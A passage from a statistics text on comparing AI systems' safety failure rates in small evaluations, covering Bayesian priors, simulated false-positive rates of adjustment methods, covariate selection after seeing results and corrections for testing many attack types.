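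The priors in Luettgau and colleagues' worked examples would strongly affect the results of a small evaluation. In their comparison of two models, the prior for the standard deviation between models lies almost entirely below 0.2 in log odds. That comparison had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed the prior. With the same prior, the unadjusted odds ratio for systems A and B in the running example would shrink from 3.06 to about 1.1. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and this check is essential in an evaluation of 60 attempts.

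They declare a difference between two systems when the systems' 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. With weak priors and intervals of equal width, this happens for equally safe systems only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the rule is strict and misses many real differences. They also treat two systems as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, which makes a finding of equivalence more likely when one system has too few attempts and therefore a wide interval. Suppose A fails 5 times in 10 and B fails 400 times in 1,000. The intervals run from about 24 to 76 per cent and from 37 to 43 per cent, so the systems would count as equivalent, although A's true failure rate could easily be 70 per cent.

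### Credible intervals and false positives

A 95 per cent credible interval does not guarantee a 5 per cent type-I error rate. Its coverage is 95 per cent on average over true values drawn from the prior, but the type-I error rate is calculated at a single true value, a difference of zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian interval had good coverage in their single-rate simulations, but this is less reassuring because they drew the true rates from a uniform distribution, which is a natural prior for such an interval.

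Suppose the estimated difference has a standard error of 12 points, and the analyst declares a difference when the credible interval excludes zero. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the analyst will wrongly declare a difference between two equally safe systems 0.2 per cent of the time. If the analyst expects B to be worse and centres the prior on a 15-point difference in that direction, with the same standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to 10 per cent, and practically every false positive makes B look worse.

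Priors on the variation between strata are harder to avoid, because a few strata provide little information about that variation. Even if the analyst knew the true effect in each of three attack types, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between types would run from about half the observed value to six times it. With six templates, it would run from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed value. Within such ranges, the prior largely determines how much the model pools and how wide the intervals are.

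Dropping the prior does not solve the problem. With three templates per system, ten attempts per template and ρ = 0.2, the standard estimate of the variance between templates is zero in about one in nine evaluations. In those evaluations, the mixed model treats all 60 attempts as independent.

### Simulating the rule's error rate

Bayesian statisticians who design clinical trials have a practical reply. They treat the posterior probability as a test statistic, and find the type-I error rate of the whole decision rule by simulation. For an AI evaluation the procedure would be:

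1. Specify equally safe systems, with a range of plausible failure rates, prompt effects and correlations within templates.
2. Simulate at least 1,000 evaluations for each combination, using the real numbers of templates, prompts and runs.
3. Run the planned analysis on each simulated evaluation and record the posterior probability that B is worse.
4. Raise the threshold for declaring a difference until the false positive rate is acceptable in the least favourable combination.

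The simulation has to include the covariate adjustment. Willard, Golchi and Moodie (2024), in *Covariate adjustment in Bayesian adaptive randomized controlled trials*, simulated trials that declared a treatment superior when its posterior probability of being better exceeded 0.99. The trials could stop early at interim analyses, which increases the risk of a false positive. Willard and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the type-I error rate of the unadjusted analysis below 5 per cent. The table gives the rates for a yes/no outcome with a 30 per cent event risk in the control group.

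| Analysis | At most 100 participants | At most 200 participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unadjusted | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Adjusted, correct model | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Adjusted, correct model, strong accurate priors on covariate effects | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Adjusted, with three irrelevant covariates added | 7.9% | 4.4% |

With at most 100 participants, adjustment nearly doubled the type-I error rate, and three useless covariates raised it further. Weakly informative priors did not prevent this. Each estimate comes from 1,000 simulated trials and has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so 5.2 and 6.3 per cent are hard to tell apart, but 7.9 per cent is clearly too high. Adjustment also increased power, so it is sensible to keep it but use fewer covariates and a stricter threshold, set with the adjusted model. In a further simulation, informative priors on the treatment effect increased power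 in the smaller trials but inflated the type-I error rate.

When a safety team applies one rule to every new model, the repetitions that define the type-I error rate are real. This weakens the objection of some Bayesians that the rate describes hypothetical repetitions and not the evidence in hand. A more serious problem is that the simulated rate holds only for the conditions the analyst simulated. If evaluators assigned the templates at random, they can avoid this dependence by using the posterior probability as the statistic in a permutation test that shuffles whole templates. The false positive rate for identical systems then stays at or below 5 per cent whatever the prior, and a poor prior only reduces power.

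## What simulations show about error rates and power

Only a few methods have a proven false positive rate, mainly exact tests and tests that shuffle randomly assigned labels. For the others, statisticians simulate thousands of small trials with a known true difference and count how often each method gives the wrong answer. These simulations provide evidence on the main dispute between the schools, about which methods keep the false positive rate at 5 per cent with a few dozen attempts and how much power they lose by doing so.

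### How a simulation measures an error rate

The procedure resembles the one for calibrating a Bayesian decision rule, except that the researcher analyses each simulated dataset with every method under study. The share of a method's p-values below 0.05 is its false positive rate if the simulated systems are equally safe, and its power if one system is less safe.

The result is itself an estimate. With R simulated evaluations and a true rejection rate of p, its standard error, called the Monte Carlo error, is

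√( p(1 − p) / R )

| Simulated evaluations | Monte Carlo error at a true rate of 5% | Usual range of results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.6–6.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 4.4–5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6–5.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.1 points | 4.8–5.2% |

A reported error rate of 6 per cent could be due to chance after 1,000 runs, but after 50,000 it clearly shows inflation. If the researcher applies every method to the same datasets, differences between methods are more precise than they appear from the table, because an unusual dataset affects all the methods.

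More simulation runs do not solve the problem of datasets on which the software fails. Schnuerch and colleagues had to drop about 0.16 per cent of runs for the Mantel-Haenszel test, too few to matter. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* dropped 0.51 per cent of runs in one scenario with no true difference. If all of those runs had produced false positives for the leave-one-out method, its error rate would have been 6.0 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent, a larger change than the Monte Carlo error.

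Inflated false positive rates also distort comparisons of power. If the true difference is two standard errors, a correctly calibrated test detects it 52 per cent of the time, while a test that underestimates the variance by a fifth detects it 60 per cent of the time. The second test has more power only because it rejects the null hypothesis more readily, which also raises its false positive rate from 5 to 8 per cent. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing power at the threshold where each method gave 5 per cent false positives. The other studies described here used the usual threshold, so some of the most powerful methods owe part of their advantage to rejecting too readily.

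### Ten methods in samples of 30 to 150

Schnuerch and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for yes/no outcomes. They simulated randomised trials of 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 participants, with two yes/no covariates that formed four strata. Each covariate either had no effect or multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.5 or 3. The risk in the control group averaged 20 per cent in every scenario, and at the strongest covariate setting it ranged from 7 per cent in one stratum to 39 per cent in another. The true difference between the groups was 0, 15 or 30 percentage points. They applied ten methods to 50,000 simulated trials in each of the 45 resulting scenarios.

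With 30 participants, standardisation with the variance formulas of Ge and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues produced the most excess false positives. The bootstrap and the score test reduced the excess only slightly. Two tests that divide the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference by its standard error did slightly worse than the bootstrap. The false positive rate of the Mantel-Haenszel test itself stayed close to 5 per cent at every sample size and covariate strength.

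Three methods were too conservative. Standardisation with either Liu and Xi's variance formula or Firth's penalty had an error rate well below the nominal 5 per cent at 30 participants. The Suissa-Shuster exact test, which ignores the covariates, stayed below 5 per cent throughout. By 120 participants, most methods had error rates close to 5 per cent.

No method had much power to detect the 15-point difference. Power rose from about 10 per cent with 30 participants to about 60 per cent with 150. Without adjustment, detecting a rise from 20 to 35 per cent with 80 per cent power would require about 135 participants per group. Power for the 30-point difference was moderate with 60 participants and nearly 99 per cent with 150.

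The formulas of Ge and Ye gave the highest power and the most false positives. The bootstrap, the score test and the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference came next. The Mantel-Haenszel test had about as much power as the two cautious versions of standardisation. So if an evaluation needs strict error control and has only categorical covariates, standardisation offers no substantial gain in power over the Mantel-Haenszel test, which is much simpler.

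The Suissa-Shuster test had the lowest power in every scenario, and the gap grew as the covariates' effects became stronger. It had less power than the other tests even when the covariates had no effect, so part of the loss must come from the test being conservative. The comparison included no other exact test.

Methods with cautious tests can still give good intervals. When a real difference existed, the 95 per cent intervals from Liu and Xi's formula and from Firth's penalty contained it close to 95 per cent of the time, while those based on Ge's and Ye's formulas, the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference and the score test were too narrow. Firth's penalty shrank the estimated difference towards zero but also made it less variable, and the estimate's typical error was smaller overall.

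### More covariates and rarer outcomes

*Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* tested standardisation under harder conditions, with six covariates, four of them continuous. One simulated trial had 250 participants and a 2.5 per cent event rate under placebo. The other had 50 participants and a 25 per cent rate. (One sentence in the paper gives 2.5 per cent for both, but the tables and appendix give 25 per cent for the smaller trial.) The table shows the false positive rates from 10,000 runs.

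| Method | 250 participants, 2.5% event rate | 50 participants, 25% event rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardisation, plug-in influence function | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| Standardisation, RobinCar2 software (Ye's formula) | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| Standardisation, leave-one-out | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Standardisation, bootstrap | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Unadjusted difference | 5.3% | 6.5% |

With 50 participants, a simple Wald test without covariate adjustment had a false positive rate of 6.5 per cent. Adjustment raised that rate by only 0.4 points with leave-one-out standard errors, but by 12 points with the plug-in method.

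With 50 participants, the plug-in method's standard errors averaged 8.4 points, when the true standard error was 11.6. By the earlier formula for an underestimated variance, this underestimate alone would produce a false positive rate of about 16 per cent. Noise in the variance estimate probably accounts for most of the rest.

The benefit of adjustment was much smaller than this drawback. For a true difference of 15 points in the smaller trial, the standard deviations of the estimates imply a power of about 25 per cent with adjustment and 21 per cent without, if both tests were correctly calibrated. In the trial with rare events, adjusting for six covariates, too many for about six events, slightly increased the variability of the estimate when no difference existed.

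### Why the results differ

The number of events explains some of the differences between these studies better than the number of participants does. A trial of 250 people with an event rate of 2.5 per cent has about six events, as many as a trial of 30 people with a rate of 20 per cent. Variance formulas that worked in Schnuerch and colleagues' trials of 120 people failed in the trial of 250. For an evaluator with 250 attempts and six failures, the results for 30 participants are more relevant than those for 150.

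The number of events is not a sufficient guide either. The trial of 50 people had about 12 events, twice as many as the trial of 250, but the plug-in formula gave it a higher false positive rate. Its six covariates were also strong, and two of them changed the odds of an event by a factor of about 7. Strong covariates leave fewer informative participants, because someone whose risk is close to zero provides little information about the coefficients. Logistic regression can evidently overfit much more than the earlier formulas imply, since they would give a false positive rate of only about 10 per cent for a linear regression with the same number of coefficients and participants.

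Schnuerch and colleagues found the opposite: error rates approached 5 per cent faster when the covariates were stronger. They used only two covariates, with odds ratios of at most 3. Neither study varied the number and strength of covariates together, so it is unclear at what point strong covariates stop helping and start causing problems.

The studies' results also differ on the bootstrap, which was too liberal with 30 participants and two covariates but well calibrated with 50 participants and six covariates. A resample of 50 people contains about 32 distinct people on average, so a model with many covariates overfits it even more than the original sample. This makes the resampled estimates vary too much, which probably offset the usual underestimate of the variance. With 50 participants, the average bootstrap standard error was 12.9 points, larger than the true 11.6. The bootstrap may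 not be as well calibrated in an evaluation with a different number of covariates.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials*, report more favorable results for adjustment when there are many possible covariates. They simulated trials with continuous outcomes and used cross-validation, under a rule fixed before the trial, to select a model that makes the estimate more precise. This gave valid inference and more power than conventional analyses. Alene and colleagues' intervals, by contrast, were too narrow when the model had to include one covariate for every five patients. The two results are compatible if cross-validation keeps needless covariates out. Neither shows that cross-validated selection would work for a yes/no outcome with a dozen failures.

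#### The quantity under test

Schnuerch and colleagues attribute some of the inflation to Ge's formula treating the study's mix of covariates as fixed. As explained earlier, that should cause few false positives when there is no difference in any stratum, and this was the case in all their scenarios with no overall difference. Overfitting is the more plausible cause, because tests using Ye's formula also rejected too often, even though it allows the mix to vary.

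Those scenarios also favour the Mantel-Haenszel test, because they satisfy its null hypothesis exactly. They don't measure its error rate for two systems that are equally safe on average but have different weaknesses.

#### Correct and incorrect models

In both studies of yes/no outcomes, the fitted regression had the same form as the model that generated the data. Standardisation is robust to a wrong model in a large randomised trial, but less so in a small one. *G-computation for increasing performances of clinical trials with individual randomization* (2024) describes simulations by Tackney and colleagues in which the treatment effect varied non-linearly with a skewed covariate. In small samples, every adjustment method was biased and the estimated variances were too small. Prompt length could be such a covariate in an AI evaluation if most prompts are short and one system starts to fail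 only on very long ones.

### Counts and rates

For counts, the choice of distribution can matter more than the covariate adjustment. Pigorsch and colleagues compared eight tests without covariates on three or four groups, the smallest with as few as six observations. When the counts followed a Poisson distribution, all eight tests controlled their error rates well. When the counts were overdispersed, the Poisson test's false positive rate reached 81 per cent. That figure is the chance of finding at least one false difference among several comparisons, so it would be lower for two systems.

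Negative binomial regression was less extreme, with a rate of about 10 per cent when the groups were small and equal in size and the average count was high. It did worse when the smallest group had the most variable counts. An AI evaluation could easily have this pattern if evaluators can afford only a few runs of a new agent that fails erratically but have many runs of a steadier predecessor.

When the groups had different variances, taking logarithms first made false positives more common as the sample grew. Suppose one system commits 3 violations in every episode and another commits 0 in half its episodes and 6 in the rest. Both average 3, but the average of log(count + 1) is 1.39 for the first and 0.97 for the second. A larger sample makes a test on the logarithms more likely to detect this difference, even though the average counts are equal.

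A linear model with robust standard errors and a bootstrap that resamples each group separately both performed well in most scenarios. The linear model rejected the null hypothesis slightly too often in small samples. The bootstrap did the same when both the samples and the average counts were small, but rejected somewhat too rarely when small samples had higher counts. Neither method lost much power. In groups of 12 to 22, most of the tests that Pigorsch and colleagues compared had similar power, and the differences in power largely reflected differences in false positive rates.

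#### Adding covariates to small samples of counts

Choi and colleagues' simulations of gene activity in 10 patients and 10 controls provide the closest evidence on adjusted counts in very small samples. Besides negative binomial regression, they tried a reversed regression, which used Firth's logistic regression to predict a person's group from the gene count and the covariates. The reversed regression doesn't require an estimate of the dispersion. An evaluator could likewise use the number of failures in an episode to predict which system produced it.

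| Irrelevant covariates | Negative binomial, low dispersion | Negative binomial, high dispersion | Reversed Firth regression, high dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 15.1% | 4.5% |

Negative binomial regression with high dispersion and five covariates still had a false positive rate of 6.7 per cent when the nominal rate was lowered to 1 per cent. Poor estimates of the dispersion do not seem to be the main cause of the excess false positives, because supplying the true value made almost no difference in the simulations without covariates. Without covariates, the error rate fell to between 5 and 6 per cent with 75 people per group.

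After Choi and colleagues equalised the false positive rates, the reversed regression had about as much power as negative binomial regression. Both lost power as irrelevant covariates were added, especially when the counts were highly dispersed. The reversed regression became too conservative when five covariates were strongly related to group membership, with a false positive rate of about 2 per cent. Randomly assigning attacks or tasks to systems prevents such a relationship except by chance.

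#### Hundreds of participants but few events

Sun and colleagues found little inflation with adjusted counts, but their simulated trials had at least 400 participants. Adjustment helped their regression of scaled counts more reliably than it helped negative binomial regression, though the latter still had more power when the covariates affected the counts in the way it assumes.

Their reanalysis of a diabetes trial with 692 participants shows how unstable adjustment can be when events are rare. During the second half of the year, patients on one insulin had 9 episodes of severe low blood sugar, and those on the other had 2 in almost the same total time. The raw rate ratio is 4.6. Adjusting for average blood sugar and the earlier rate of severe episodes changed the results as follows:

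| Method | Unadjusted rate ratio (95% interval) | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative binomial regression | 4.6 (0.98–21) | 8.8 (1.15–67) |
| Regression of scaled counts | 4.6 (0.99–21) | 6.4 (1.09–38) |

Both differences became statistically significant after adjustment, based on 11 episodes. The exact test for two rates gives a p-value of about 0.06, even if we assume that no patient was prone to repeated episodes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that unadjusted estimates may be preferable with data this sparse. The same advice seems right for an agent evaluation with hundreds of episodes and a handful of violations.

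### Independent participants and related prompts

These simulations treat participants as independent. Many AI evaluations instead run both systems on the same prompts or make several attempts from each template. All the methods Schnuerch and colleagues compared would need modification to protect against clustering. In the earlier example of 60 attempts from six templates, ignoring the clusters caused more false positives than any choice of variance formula in the simulations above.

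Turning the same data into more observations does not make up for a small sample. The win odds for a trial of 100 people are calculated from thousands of pairwise comparisons, but Scheidegger and colleagues note that the quality of the approximation still depends on the number of people.

For paired yes/no prompts, the error rates that Fagerland and colleagues calculated for McNemar's test are more relevant than any of these trials. For paired counts or clustered attempts, evaluators have to rely mainly on shuffling whole pairs or clusters, or on simulating their own design.

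These results also may not transfer to evaluations with unequal group sizes. Schnuerch and colleagues gave each participant an equal chance of either treatment, whereas evaluators often compare a few runs of a new system with a large archive of old ones. The old and new systems may also not have faced comparable attacks, and none of the error rates above accounts for red-teamers choosing their targets.

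Even so, the simulations give reasonable guidance for the running example, in which evaluators randomly assigned 60 independent attacks and 19 succeeded. Those 19 successes are more events than in Schnuerch and colleagues' trials of 60 people, and about as many as in their trials of 90. At that size, the main variance formulas differ only moderately, and the simpler Mantel-Haenszel test performs almost as well. Adding four more covariates would bring the example closer to the conditions in which standardisation had a false positive rate of 17 or 18 per cent.

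### Error control and power by method

The table combines the simulations with the proofs and calculations from earlier sections. Except in the rows for paired prompts and clusters, it assumes that attempts are independent and that evaluators assigned them at random.

| Method | False positives at a nominal 5% | Power | Conditions of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mantel-Haenszel test | Close to 5% from 30 attempts | Similar to cautious standardisation | A few categorical covariates; null of no difference in any stratum |
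| Shuffling within strata | At most 5% | Some loss when few distinct results are possible | Categorical covariates; very small samples |
| Suissa-Shuster exact test | Below 5% | Lowest of the ten methods for yes/no outcomes | No important covariate |
| McNemar's test, mid-p | At most 5% in the published calculations | Close to the large-sample version | Yes/no outcomes on paired prompts |
| Standardisation, Ge's or Ye's formula | Inflated at 30; 17% at 50 with six covariates (Ye) | Highest, partly because of false positives | About 120 attempts or more, few covariates, failures not rare |
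| Standardisation, Liu and Xi's formula | Well below 5% at 30 | Low at first, competitive from about 90 | Continuous covariates; reliable intervals |
| Standardisation, Firth's penalty | Well below 5% at 30 | Similar to Liu and Xi's formula | Separation; some shrinkage of the estimate is acceptable |
| Standardisation, leave-one-out | 5.5–6.9% in two difficult scenarios | Modest gain over no adjustment, none with very rare events | Several covariates or rare failures |
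| Standardisation, bootstrap | Inflated at 30; 3.6–4.9% in the two difficult scenarios | Intermediate | Moderate samples in which most resamples can be fitted |
| Shuffled labels with an adjusted score | At most 5% | Close to ordinary regression in large samples | Many or continuous covariates |
| Poisson regression | Up to 81% across several overdispersed groups | Misleading when counts are overdispersed | Counts that really follow a Poisson distribution |
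| Negative binomial regression | 9% with 10 per group, 15% with five covariates | Good when the model is right | Hundreds of episodes, or a recalibrated null distribution |
| Reversed Firth regression | 2–5% with 10 per group | Similar to negative binomial regression | Small samples of overdispersed counts |
| Regression of scaled counts | Near 5% from 400 participants | Gains from useful covariates even if the count model is wrong | Large samples with enough events |
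| Bayesian model with covariates | 6–8% at 100 participants, using a threshold set without adjustment | Higher than without adjustment | Threshold set by simulating the adjusted analysis |
| Shuffling whole clusters | At most 5% | Low with few clusters | Repeated attempts from the same template, attacker or scenario |

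## Choosing covariates and subgroups after seeing the results

The error rates given so far apply when the analyst chose one analysis before seeing the results. An evaluator with 60 scored attempts could adjust for attack type, language, prompt length or nothing, and also compare the systems on each attack type separately. Each of these tests may be valid by itself, but reporting the most favourable one raises the false positive rate.

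In the running example, whether the difference is significant depends on the choice of test. The unadjusted Wald test gives a p-value of 0.045, while the Mantel-Haenszel test, which adjusts for attack type, gives 0.14. B's developer would probably prefer the adjusted test and a competitor the unadjusted one, and each could defend its choice as standard practice.

### Picking the best of several tests

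Adjusted and unadjusted tests produce false positives on partly different datasets. In a large sample, the correlation between the two test statistics is √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in outcomes that the covariate explains. In the running example, attack type explains about a third of the variance, so the correlation is 0.82. If the systems were equally safe, at least one of the two tests would give a false positive about 7.7 per cent of the time, although each has a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

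Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 comparisons between two groups of 20 people drawn from the same population for each of several choices that researchers often leave open. One choice was whether to adjust for gender, which had no relation to the outcome. They ran a t-test, a regression that adjusted for gender, and a regression that also let the difference between the groups depend on gender (an interaction), and counted a significant result in any of the three as a finding.

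| Choice left open | False positives at a nominal 5% |
| --- | --- |
| Two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the result is not yet significant | 7.7% |
| Gender as a covariate or an interaction | 11.7% |
| Leaving out one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure, extra people and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Most of the increase in false positives from gender probably comes from testing the interaction. The interaction test is almost independent of the test for an overall difference, and two independent tests at 5 per cent produce at least one false positive 9.75 per cent of the time. People evaluating AI systems have similar choices, such as which of two graders to trust, whether to run another batch of attempts and which safeguard settings to compare.

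Simmons and colleagues also obtained a false positive in a real experiment. Students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for father's age, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040, compared with 0.33 without the covariate. Father's age was one of 11 things the students had reported besides their dates of birth. The researchers had also left out a third song and checked for significance after about every ten participants.

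Data cleaning involves more choices of this kind. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, found that combining several ways of preprocessing reaction times could easily raise the false positive rate to 17 per cent. Evaluators of AI agents make comparable decisions about how to treat episodes that time out and answers that partly refuse the request.

Among other remedies, Simmons and colleagues propose reporting every adjusted result alongside the unadjusted one. They reject lowering the significance threshold to match the number of choices, because nobody can say how many choices there were. They also argue that Bayesian methods do not solve the problem, because choosing a prior is an additional choice for the analyst.

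### Fixing the covariates or letting the data choose

The simplest protection is to name the covariates before the evaluation, as US and European regulators require for drug trials. But *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (Van Lancker, Díaz and Vansteelandt, 2024) argues that researchers often can't know in advance which covariates matter or what form their effects take. It proposes letting an algorithm use the data to choose covariates, provided the analyst fixes the algorithm and the list of candidates beforehand and the test remains valid after the selection.

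Ordinary tests can fail badly when covariates are chosen after seeing the results. In *Flexible covariate-adjusted exact tests of randomized treatment effects*, Stephens, Tchetgen Tchetgen and De Gruttola studied this problem for an HIV education trial in Tanzania that randomised 30 communities and recorded more than 20 covariates. An evaluation that assigns 30 attack templates to two systems would have much the same structure.

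They tried three selection rules. Two used forward selection, which starts with no covariates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a criterion. With k coefficients and n observations, the two criteria were

AIC = 2k − 2 · log-likelihood

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · log-likelihood

Lower AIC and BIC values are better, so each extra coefficient has to improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. At n = 20 the penalty per coefficient is 2 for AIC and 3 for BIC. The third rule, the adaptive lasso, starts with all the covariates and penalises large coefficients, setting the coefficients of less useful covariates to exactly zero.

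The first simulations had independent outcomes and 25 candidate covariates, five of which predicted the outcome. With ten people in each of two groups, AIC selected about ten covariates on average. Ordinary regression had a false positive rate below 5 per cent when the covariates were fixed in advance, but up to 25 per cent after selection. A method related to standardisation fits a separate regression in each group. Its false positive rate was 12 per cent with fixed covariates and 39 to 52 per cent after selection by AIC or BIC.

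For clustered outcomes, Stephens and colleagues used generalised estimating equations (GEE), a form of regression with cluster-robust standard errors.

| Clusters per group | GEE tests after selection | Permutation test after selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | up to 25% | about 5% |
| 15 to 25 | 6–13% | about 5% |
| 50 or more | about 5% | about 5% |

AIC caused the most false positives and the adaptive lasso the fewest. The GEE tests also produced too many false positives with fixed covariates when there were 25 or fewer clusters per group, so selection was not the only cause.

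The permutation test worked because the analyst selected the covariates from models that left out the treatment label. Every shuffle of the labels would lead to the same selection, so the analyst only has to select once and the usual proof of validity applies. If the selection had used the label, the analyst would have to repeat it in every shuffle. A confidence interval takes more work even when the selection ignores the label, because the analyst has to repeat the selection for each candidate value of the difference.

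However, selecting covariates did not always help. With 10 or 15 people per group, the permutation test had less power after selection by AIC (53 to 67 per cent) than with no adjustment (58 to 70 per cent). BIC and the adaptive lasso improved power at every sample size. When some covariates had curved effects that the models did not include, power in the smallest groups was 22 per cent without adjustment and 34 to 47 per cent with BIC or the lasso. Adjusting for five covariates fixed in advance, three of them useless, achieved much of that gain, with power of 34 per cent.

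### Selection with cross-fitting

Van Lancker and colleagues add a covariate selection step to standardisation. An algorithm such as stepwise regression or the lasso selects covariates from the agreed list, separately for each system, before the analyst fits the final regression. In a large randomised sample, choosing the wrong covariates reduces precision but does not bias the estimate or its standard error, provided the algorithm selects few covariates (Van Lancker and colleagues suggest fewer than √n).

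For 60 attempts, this rule would allow seven covariates. Judging by the earlier simulations with six, that is too many for an evaluation with 19 failures.

Cross-fitting removes the need for that limit by selecting and fitting the model on different attempts from those it predicts. The analyst divides the attempts into, say, five parts, selects and fits the models on four of them, predicts the outcomes in the fifth, and repeats this for each part. The leave-one-out variance estimate described earlier separates fitting from prediction in a similar way. The estimated difference is

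δ̂ = (1/n) · Σ { p̂ᵢ(B) − p̂ᵢ(A) ± [ yᵢ − p̂ᵢ ] / πᵢ }

with a plus for attempts on B and a minus for attempts on A. Here πᵢ is the proportion of attempts that went to the same system as attempt i. The last term is necessary because predictions from other parts of the data no longer add up to each system's observed failures. If πᵢ is the known probability of assignment instead of the observed proportion, the estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size. Its standard error still relies on a large sample.

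Van Lancker and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials per scenario, based on a real stroke trial with a yes/no outcome. With 200 patients, one-sided tests at a nominal 2.5 per cent level had false positive rates of 2.6 to 3.0 per cent after stepwise selection and 2.8 to 2.9 per cent with cross-fitting. With 500 patients, the rates were 2.5 or 2.6 per cent. Selecting covariates from a longer list gave hardly more power than fixing the three truly predictive ones in advance. With 200 patients, power was 14 to 15 per cent with selection, 14 per cent with the fixed covariates and 11 per cent without adjustment.

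Their simulations all had at least 200 patients. In the running example, dividing the attempts into five parts would leave about 24 attempts on A for choosing A's covariates, and only about five of those would be failures.

With a few dozen attempts, it seems better to fix one or two covariates in advance. Evaluators who have logs from an older system can use them to choose the covariates, because that choice cannot depend on the new comparison's results. If they must select covariates from the current data, they should do so without the system label and use a permutation test.

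### Covariates that the system influences

Neither side of this dispute defends adjusting for anything that happens after the system starts to respond. The guarantees of Van Lancker and colleagues hold only for covariates measured before assignment. This rules out response length, refusal style and the number of turns, because the system helps determine them.

Adjusting for such a variable can hide a real difference. Suppose A and B each receive 100 attacks. A answers 20 and refuses the rest, while B answers 60, and half of each system's answers are harmful. A therefore fails on 10 per cent of attacks and B on 30 per cent. But both systems fail on half of the attacks they answer and none of those they refuse, so an analysis that adjusts for refusal finds no difference. The adjustment removes the effect of B's lower refusal rate, which is why B is less safe.

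Comparing only long conversations can also create a difference between equally safe systems. Suppose half the attacks are hard and half are easy, and both systems fail on 60 per cent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, so each fails 30 per cent of the time overall. A has long conversations only when the attack is hard, while B asks so many clarifying questions that all its conversations are long. Among long conversations, A fails 60 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, so B seems to fail half as often as A.

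Adjusting for a covariate that the system can influence can bias the comparison, even with random assignment and a larger sample. Shuffling the system labels does not fix this, because the shuffle assumes that each attempt would have had the same covariates on either system. Evaluators can safely adjust for the planned number of turns or the length of the opening prompt. They should be careful with attack types that a grader assigns after reading the whole transcript, since the system's replies may influence the grader's choice.

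### Comparing systems on each attack type

Evaluators often want to know where a system is weak as well as whether it is worse overall. If two equally safe systems are compared in m independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m

If two systems do not differ on any attack type and each type is tested independently at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14 per cent for three attack types, 34 per cent for eight and 64 per cent for 20. The true figures may be lower, because exact tests on small groups of attempts usually reject a true null hypothesis less than 5 per cent of the time.

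The number of tests includes any the analyst would have run if the data had looked different. An analyst who scans a table of eight attack types and tests only the largest gap has in effect tested all eight. The count rises if the analyst also tries grouping the attacks by language, length or topic. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* identifies such improvised groupings as a major source of false positives.

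Holm's method keeps the chance of making even one false positive across m tests to at most 5 per cent, however the tests depend on one another. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with 0.05/(m − j + 1), stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the p-values before that one count as significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. It compares the j-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 · j/m, finds the largest j that meets its threshold, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence. The two methods can give quite different results, as these hypothetical p-values for eight attack types show.

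| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five differences are significant without correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm. Holm suits a published claim that a system is worse on a particular attack type. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening hundreds of behaviours to decide which need more testing, where missing a problem may be worse than raising a false alarm.

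Neither correction can make up for too few attempts per type. With eight attack types and four attempts per system on each, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 0.029, so the Holm correction could never detect a difference. Each system would need at least six attempts per type, or 96 attempts across both systems. Even then, Holm could detect a difference only if, on some type, one system failed every attempt and the other failed none.

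### Two examples from language models

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, trained four language models on Arabic poetry, proverbs or cultural facts and tested whether this improved the models' understanding of idioms, proverbs and culture. They repeated each test with three orderings of the answer options. Five of 72 exact McNemar tests had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce 3.6 on average. Their detailed results list 96 such tests, which would raise the number expected by chance to 4.8.

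Attia and colleagues therefore treat the individual results as descriptive and rely on eight tests that pool the models. The test for the effect of poetry on idioms has a p-value of 0.021, and they call the effect reliable. But Holm's method multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, which would raise this one to 0.17. The improvement may be real, but this is weak evidence for it.

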